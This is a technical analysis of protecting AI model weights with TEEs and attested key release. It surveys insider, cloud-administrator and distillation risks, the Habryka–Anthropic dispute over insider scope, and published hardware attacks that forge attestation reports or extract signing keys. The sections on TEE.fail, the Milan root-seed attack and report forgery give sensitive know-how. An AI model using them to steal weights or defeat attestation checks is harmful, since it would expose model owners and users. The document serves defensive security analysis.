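A thief who copies files from a storage bucket gets the encrypted weights and perhaps the wrapped data key stored beside them. The KMS unwraps that key only for a computer that produces valid evidence, so the thief can't read the weights. The thief still learns roughly how large the model is, because AES-GCM hardly changes the length of a file.

The thief can also keep the files and try to decrypt them later. A break-in at the KMS could make that possible, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic also name advances in codebreaking, cheaper computing power and quantum computers. Recovering a 256-bit AES key would still be impractical with known quantum attacks, so the encryption of the files themselves is probably safe.

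Key delivery may be easier to attack. If the VM used an RSA key pair, a large enough quantum computer could derive the private key from the public one. Someone who had recorded the broker's reply could then recover the data key if they could also break the reply's HTTPS encryption. The same attack would expose a data key wrapped with RSA. Owners whose weights will stay sensitive for decades should use quantum-resistant methods to wrap and deliver keys.

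### An intruder who controls the host

An intruder with full control of the host can read its disks and network traffic, and can start, pause or stop any VM. The attestation check prevents the intruder from getting a key for a VM they built, and the TEE hides the approved VM's memory. But the approved VM gets all its files and messages through the host, where the intruder can tamper with them.

For example, the VM has to look up the address of the KMS, open an encrypted connection and read the reply. The intruder can impersonate the address server and send a malformed reply. If the software in the VM mishandles it, the intruder may be able to run their own code next to the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that any program inside the TEE that talks to an outside server could have such bugs. They recommend limiting the VM to the services it needs and updating that list whenever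 the image changes.

The intruder may also be able to use the model. The front-end server that checks accounts and enforces usage limits is often outside the TEE, where the intruder can bypass it. If the serving code answers every request that reaches it, the intruder can send as many prompts as the GPUs can handle. To prevent this, the serving code itself has to verify that each request comes from an authorized user.

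Encryption doesn't hide traffic patterns. Cohere acknowledges that an observer can still see the timing and size of messages and which model a customer calls. If a hospital sends one long request each time it discharges a patient, the observer can count discharges without reading the requests. The software can pad messages to a standard size, but this uses more bandwidth and doesn't hide when the hospital is active.

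The intruder can also switch the VM off. This reveals nothing directly, but an outage puts pressure on the model owner's staff to loosen the release policy and restore service.

### Administrators at the cloud provider and the customer

A cloud administrator has many of the same powers without having to break in. They may also have access to the control plane, the interfaces for shutting down, copying and reconfiguring cloud services. An administrator who can control only the host can't read the weights or the key, but one whose access includes the KMS may be able to edit the policy, as described earlier.

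The administrator can still start a second copy of the approved VM on suitable hardware. The broker will release the key to it, because the copy is a genuine confidential VM running approved software. The administrator can then test attacks on the copy without disturbing the customer's service. An owner can make this harder by limiting how many VMs may receive the key and investigating unexpected requests.

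Providers can also restrict their own staff. AWS designed its Nitro System to prevent any operator access and guarantees this in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such restrictions hard to verify, although a third party has reviewed Nitro's. Such restrictions help against a single dishonest employee, but they depend on the provider to keep them in place.

On a customer's premises, the TEE hides the weights from the customer's administrator, as it does from any other host administrator. This administrator can usually also reach the hardware (the next section covers physical attacks). They probably have a legitimate account on the service too, so the model's answers may be the easiest thing for them to copy.

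The customer also takes a risk. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that the platform operator can't assume the model owner's software is harmless, because it might contain malicious code or try to break into the host. The memory encryption that hides the weights from the administrator also prevents the customer's security tools from examining that software while it runs.

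### Employees who can reach unencrypted weights

Unless training takes place in a TEE, an employee of the model owner who can read the weights on the training cluster can copy them without a decryption key. The employee never sends the broker a request, so the attestation check can't prevent the copying and the broker's logs don't record it.

Staff may also still need readable copies after deployment for fine-tuning or for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave both activities out of their design and warn that an insecure backup may defeat the protection of the weights. Deleting spare copies leaves fewer places to steal from, but it can't recover a copy that someone has already taken.

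The owner therefore needs ordinary access controls for these copies. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it announces changes to its safety policy, still lists security plans from October 2024. They include the following:

- approval by more than one person, with a stated reason, before an employee gets access to weights
- temporary access with as few permissions as possible
- research tools that work without giving staff direct access to weights
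- fake weights that reveal an intruder who tries to take them.

Anthropic described these plans as non-binding but said many of the measures on the full list were already in place. The list doesn't show which of them protect its weights today.

### Approved code is not the same as safe code

The attestation check stops a developer who can change the serving code, which will receive the key, from running a changed version the owner hasn't approved. The developer can still get the key by persuading reviewers to accept a harmful change, or by hiding the change in a library that the image includes. An attacker who has taken over an innocent developer's computer can also slip code into a program while the developer is writing it.

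An approved image with a serious flaw, even an accidental one, still has the right hash and passes every attestation check, so the broker sends it the key. For example, an inference server might have a new diagnostic feature that saves part of its memory to a log when a request fails, then sends the log to a monitoring service outside the VM. Reviewers see an ordinary debugging tool, and the owner approves the new image. Months later, an accidentally malformed request causes a failure while the data key is still in memory. The log now contains the key and part of a user's prompt, and the platform operator can read both.

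Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in the image's operating system kernel, or in a large library such as PyTorch, endangers the whole TEE. A malicious update to one library could also add code that finds the data key and sends it out hidden in normal network traffic. Once the owner has approved an image containing that update, attestation won't reveal the problem.

Limiting how much data can leave the VM won't stop an attacker from sending out the data key, because the key is so small. The serving code can reduce the risk by erasing the key after it has loaded the weights, as long as the VM can't request the key again with a valid token. The attacker would then have to send out the weights instead. At 1 MB/s, a terabyte would take more than 11 days, which gives the owner a chance to notice.

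### Copying and misusing a model through its answers

A user can copy some of a model's behavior without access to its weights. In distillation, the user collects the model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to imitate them. One million answers of 1,000 tokens each would provide a billion tokens of training text. The copy may perform worse, but it can learn abilities the answers demonstrate. Key release can't prevent this, because the answers have to leave the TEE for the service to be useful.

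Hiding prompts from the model owner can make distillation harder to detect. With an ordinary API, the owner can look for accounts that send unusually large or systematic sets of questions. In a confidential deployment, that check would have to run inside the VM, using code that the customer also accepts.

Developers already treat distillation as a problem in its own right. The changelog in Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in 2024 the company dropped a commitment to prevent distillation of its less capable models but still considered distillation a concern for more capable ones. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest assessment, mentions defenses against distillation separately from an appendix on weight security.

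The check also doesn't cover harmful use by authorized users. A customer may ask a model for help with a cyberattack even when the server running it has provided perfect attestation evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused its Claude models. For some dangers, such misuse may matter more than theft. Anthropic considered attackers with basic technical training who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It judged that many people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around its safeguards, than through stolen weights.

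If an owner builds a safety classifier into the approved image, attestation will show that the classifier is present but not how well it works. rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier.

### What Cohere and NVIDIA exclude

Cohere and NVIDIA each publish a list of risks that their confidential systems don't remove, Cohere for its hosted service and NVIDIA for its Kubernetes design.

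| Risk | Cohere | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the service | Remains | Not covered |
| Flaws in the approved application | Not listed | Not covered |
| Message timing and size | Remains | Not listed |
| Side channels, such as timing leaks in the processor | Remains | Not listed |
| Deep physical access to the hardware | Remains | Not listed |
| Network and storage outside the TEE | Client traffic is encrypted; storage not listed | Not covered |

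The most important difference between NVIDIA and Cohere is in how they address flaws in approved software. NVIDIA says that running verified software in a TEE doesn't prevent vulnerabilities in that software. Cohere says its design detects attempts to replace the expected code, but its list of remaining risks doesn't mention bugs in the expected code. Cohere does make the container images open source, so outsiders can look for bugs.

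Customers can't inspect some of the firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and cloud platform because, according to Cohere, they are closed source. Attestation can show that these parts are genuine and which version is running, but customers have to trust the suppliers about how the parts behave. Cohere also treats the customer's own computer as trusted, so malware there could read a prompt before it is encrypted.

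NVIDIA excludes network security, so whoever deploys the application must handle it. If two programs in separate confidential VMs exchange prompts over an unencrypted connection, the host can read the prompts even if both programs pass attestation. The programs need their own secure channel. Neither company's list mentions distillation or harmful use by authorized customers.

### Are a cloud provider's executives insiders?

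In November 2025, a public dispute began over whom Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in May 2025. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company had promised protection against corporate espionage teams but probably couldn't stop teams working for its own cloud providers.

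That version set a security standard called ASL-3 for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised that such models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The attackers in scope included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. But a footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

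Habryka reasoned that because customers could use Claude in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud regions, the weights must be in many ordinary data centers. A senior executive could give an espionage team physical access to a server there and have someone alter the access logs. The team could also redirect traffic meant for a new server to a different machine. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he thought the company promised more in its policy than it delivered.

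Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to every deployment, including those in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the threat was out of scope. He thought "insider" naturally covered people at partner companies with authorized access, and he doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

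On the wording alone, Habryka has the better case. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic, in explaining the change, referred to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. Another clause required the company to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. In Karnofsky's favor, the footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access, without specifying who must employ them. Anthropic's policy also let its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer settle unintended ambiguities, so the company could adopt Karnofsky's reading.

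Karnofsky then narrowed his reading in the comments under Habryka's post. He said he had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people authorized to access the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems. By that definition, an executive who can enter the data center but has no permission to access the weights is not excluded. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult for such a person to get the weights, though he wasn't confident. Habryka thought it was feasible, and neither offered a test of the actual servers.

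They also disagreed about motive. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a theft would be a felony and would do Microsoft permanent damage. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had committed emissions fraud despite similar risks. These are personal guesses about how likely an attack is. The policy, however, named groups of attackers and did not limit its promise to those with a strong motive.

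The wording mattered because the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Habryka as calling the old policy "obviously unworkable".

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, omits both the list of attackers and the definition of a sophisticated insider, although its changelog still mentions the 2025 exclusion. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. At the highest capability level, these standards include protection even against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access." Under these standards,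 companies bound by a credible shared safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights, which could exempt a cloud provider if such a regime existed and covered it. The policy still doesn't specify whether a provider's executives are insiders.

With attested key release, that question would matter less for people who control only the host. A provider employee with full administrator rights could no longer read the weights from memory. Redirecting a new server's traffic to an ordinary machine would also fail, because that machine couldn't pass attestation. These protections require a design that keeps out the provider's hypervisor. The trusted loader Anthropic described in 2025 did not yet do this.

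An executive who can direct several teams would be harder to stop, because they might control the KMS or the verifier as well as the host. They could also redirect the traffic to a genuine confidential server in a laboratory, since the evidence normally shows what a machine is but not its location. The owner could accept only chips on an approved list, but would probably have to rely on the provider to say where each chip is. If the laboratory's server received the key, the safety of the weights would depend on how well its hardware withstood attackers with physical access.

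## Hardware attacks that defeat the check

A key broker relies on signed reports rather than examining the machine itself. It trusts these reports because only a genuine chip should hold the signing key. An attacker who extracts that key from one processor can sign a false report about any machine.

Suppose an attacker has copied a model's encrypted files and has the signing key of a processor the policy accepts. On an ordinary server, they write a report with the approved image's hashes, which are not secret, debugging marked as off, and their own public key. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker signs a new report for every challenge. The verifier finds a valid signature and matching measurements, so the broker encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key. The same forgery could cause a user's software to send prompts to the attacker's server.

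An attack that reads the memory of one running VM does less damage than the theft of a processor's signing key. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed that a malicious hypervisor could recover encryption keys and passwords from an AMD SEV-SNP VM. A host administrator might use such an attack to take a data key after it was properly released, but they would need the approved VM to be running on a machine they controlled, and they would get only that VM's secrets. A stolen signing key works from anywhere the broker accepts requests, for every model whose policy accepts that processor.

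*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) showed that an attacker could buy an AMD processor, extract its signing key through a physical attack, and use the key against VMs on other people's machines.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a signing key from a recent Intel server processor (*TEE.fail*, 2026), an attack they made public in October 2025. They used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot, to record encrypted data travelling to and from memory. The interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system kernel, which the platform operator already has. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes.

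The memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. If a program looks up different values depending on a secret key, the pattern of repeated values can reveal the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

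The Intel machine had a 5th Gen Xeon processor and Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a policy requiring current firmware would have accepted it. Because TDX and the older SGX depend on the same Intel component for attestation, the researchers could use the stolen key to sign any TDX or SGX report on a computer with no protection.

The researchers defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU, by presenting genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer. They passed NVIDIA's check while running two applications outside any TEE, one of them a front end for a language model. The hash that ties GPU reports to the CPU's report doesn't prevent this, because anyone who can forge the CPU's report can put any hash in it. *C8s* calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" because the GPU depends on it. A policy requiring eight GPUs would force the attacker to get eight fresh GPU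 reports, but they might be able to do so by renting a confidential GPU server for a few minutes.

The AMD result was narrower. On a Zen 5 EPYC processor, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from encryption software running inside a confidential VM, despite Ciphertext Hiding, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory. These keys belonged to the application, and the researchers did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The result therefore shows that an attacker can steal secrets from one machine, but not that they can forge AMD reports. The Dell servers in NVIDIA's example validation also use Zen 5 processors.

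Chuang and colleagues did not report recovering model weights either. The method works best on data with few possible values, and weights vary too much. Keys are a more likely target. In another test, the researchers took a private key directly from a blockchain program's SGX enclave without attacking attestation. A similar attack might recover the temporary private key that a VM uses to decrypt the broker's reply, and so expose the data key.

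### Older memory attacks and a software-only attack

Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers but targeted older servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap only recorded data. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses, and its device behaved normally until the attacker switched it on, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where some of Battering RAM's developers work, says the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Intel acknowledges that attackers could use either method to target SGX attestation keys.

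*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports an earlier attack, by some of the same researchers, that broke SEV-SNP attestation with only one-time access to a memory module. According to the paper, AMD and Intel have since added checks against the attack. Battering RAM shows the limits of such fixes. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists both Battering RAM and TEE.fail as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading peer-reviewed conference.

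An attack published in May 2026 needs no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote-management controller.

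AMD had designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Firmware version v signs with a key derived from sᵥ. Someone who breaks version 3 can compute the keys for versions 2 and 1, but would have to reverse the hash to get the key for version 4. A broker can therefore normally trust the version number in a report.

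Shen and Qin used a flaw in old firmware to run their own code on a Milan chip's security processor, then exploited missing write protection on its fuses to get the root seed. An attacker with the seed can compute the key for every firmware version, so setting a minimum version in the release policy no longer helps. An owner would do better to refuse all Milan processors. NVIDIA's component list for the Fortanix design includes the EPYC 7003 series, which includes Milan.

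| Attack | Hardware | Access and equipment | What the attacker gains | Effect on GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail on Intel | 5th Gen Xeon, DDR5 | Memory slot and host kernel; under $1,000 | A key for forging TDX and SGX reports | Passed with another computer's GPU evidence |
| TEE.fail on AMD | Zen 5 EPYC, DDR5 | Memory-bus access; same type of interposer | An application's signing keys | Not reported |
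| WireTap | 3rd Gen Xeon, DDR4 | Memory-bus interposer | SGX secrets, possibly including attestation keys | Not reported |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 servers with SGX or SEV-SNP | Motherboard; under €50, according to KU Leuven | Read and write access to SGX memory | Not reported |
| BadRAM | AMD servers with SEV-SNP | A memory module, once; about $10, according to De Meulemeester and Wilke | A way around SEV-SNP attestation | Not reported |
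| Milan root-seed attack | EPYC 7413 | Host administrator rights and firmware access | Keys for forging reports from any firmware version | Not reported |

### What the NVIDIA analysis could and could not check

The study by Gu and colleagues is the most detailed outside look at NVIDIA's side of the system. They attached one H100 to an AMD confidential VM and examined six routes by which data and commands travel between them. The weaknesses they found were in the information that accompanies bulk data, not in its encryption:

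- The host can change the pointers that organize commands to the GPU's management processor, which could make it skip, repeat or reorder them.
- Transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so the timing can reveal their size.
- The host can tamper with the signal that the GPU has finished erasing freed memory, although the researchers did not show that any data survived.

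Gu and colleagues did not recover weights or session keys through any of these weaknesses, but they marked the security of the route that carries the weights as "unknown" because it runs through closed-source NVIDIA software.

The GPU's firmware is also closed. NVIDIA's talk and patents identify different processors inside the GPU as the one responsible for attestation, and the researchers could not determine from outside which one is. They collected attestation reports and certificates, but neither they nor Chuang and colleagues reported trying to extract the GPU's signing key. Neither study therefore shows how well that key would withstand an attack.

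The weights are probably harder to reach physically on the GPU than in the server's main memory. GPU memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The connections between Hopper GPUs are easier targets because they carry unencrypted traffic in the multi-GPU mode. Someone who could tap those links or their switches might read or alter the traffic.

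### How the manufacturers responded

Intel says TEE.fail does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Its announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists 4th and 5th Gen Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel explained that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not stop them from altering or replaying data. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer processors, but only as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a processor update can't change how the memory encryption works. Existing servers will therefore remain exposed.

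AMD responded similarly in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. That reason can't apply to the Milan attack, which requires only the control over host software that SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. Shen and Qin say AMD acknowledged the firmware flaw and issued a security brief about it.

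According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model includes attackers who tap the connection between CPU and GPU, replace GPU firmware or remove the card, but not attackers who open the chip package. In its early H100 release notes, NVIDIA warned that someone with physical access might record encrypted traffic and try to break it, because that release could not replace its encryption keys during use. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't include a response. NVIDIA can't fix the Intel weakness behind the forged CPU reports.

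### Guarded data centers and customers' premises

In a well-run cloud data center, an attacker would have to get past guards and cameras, open the right server and install an interposer unnoticed. They would also need control of the host's kernel. Together, these requirements are a serious obstacle for outsiders and most employees.

But guards protect only the machines in their building. If the release policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and forge a report. They would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the broker. Requiring a separate login for key requests would help, unless the attacker could steal that login too. Guards also do little against the Milan attack, which an intruder could carry out over the network.

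When a model runs on a customer's premises, the customer the owner wants to protect the weights from has physical access to the server, control of the kernel and as much time as they need. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they assume someone trustworthy guards the server. As Chuang and colleagues point out, many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator, and protecting weights from a customer is one of them.

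Attested key release still protects weights at a customer's site from employees with ordinary administrator tools and from many intruders on the customer's network. With current processors, the model's owner should not expect it to stop a determined customer who is willing to spend $1,000 on equipment and break the contract. These processors don't meet RAND's requirement that the TEE resist physical attacks. For a very valuable model, the owner would need physical protection that the customer doesn't control, such as a sealed enclosure that erases the keys when opened. Without such protection, it is safer to keep the model off the site.

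The customer's own data is less exposed to hardware attacks, because the customer controls the building and a model owner elsewhere can't easily attach a device to the customer's memory.

### Releasing keys only to known machines

Chuang and colleagues suggest approving individual processors known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects are already introducing such lists or checks of a server's location. A list helps because each processor has its own signing key and certificate. An attacker can still forge reports with a key from a processor they bought, but the certificate will identify that processor, and the broker will refuse the reports. The attacker then has to extract a key from a machine on the list.

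The policy should list GPUs as well, and record which server each one is in. That would block GPU evidence borrowed from an unlisted computer, but the attacker could still try to rent a listed GPU and get a fresh report from it.

AMD also lets a cloud provider load its own signing key onto its processors. Accepting only that key would limit release to the provider's machines without listing each one. However, delivering the provider's key depends on the processor's own key, so an attacker who steals a processor's root seed might get both keys.

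A certificate shows which processor signed a report, but not where it is or who has handled it. Intel says platform owners can demonstrate which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. To rely on that, a model owner would want evidence of several other things:

- Someone trustworthy matched the certificate to the physical server after installation.
- Nobody had an opportunity to extract the key before then. A key taken during shipping would still work after the server reached a guarded building.
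- Staff inspect the memory slots and record every occasion when someone opens the server.
- The owner removes a processor from the list before it leaves for repair or resale.

Most of this evidence has to come from the cloud provider or an outside auditor. An audit of the building is not enough unless it also covers the list of processors.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses network measurements to reject some false claims about a machine's location. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a machine that replies within 1 millisecond is at most 100 km away. An attacker can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

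A location test can't distinguish a guarded data center from a laboratory across town. An attacker with a stolen signing key could also rent an ordinary server in the right building, have it answer the test, and forward the data key elsewhere. The test is therefore useful alongside a list of processors but is a poor replacement for it.

A list also makes it harder to replace servers. If a listed server fails, its replacement can't get the key until the owner has approved the new processor and GPUs, so the provider needs to register spare machines in advance. On a customer's premises, a list can keep the key from going to a different building, but the customer can still physically open a listed server.
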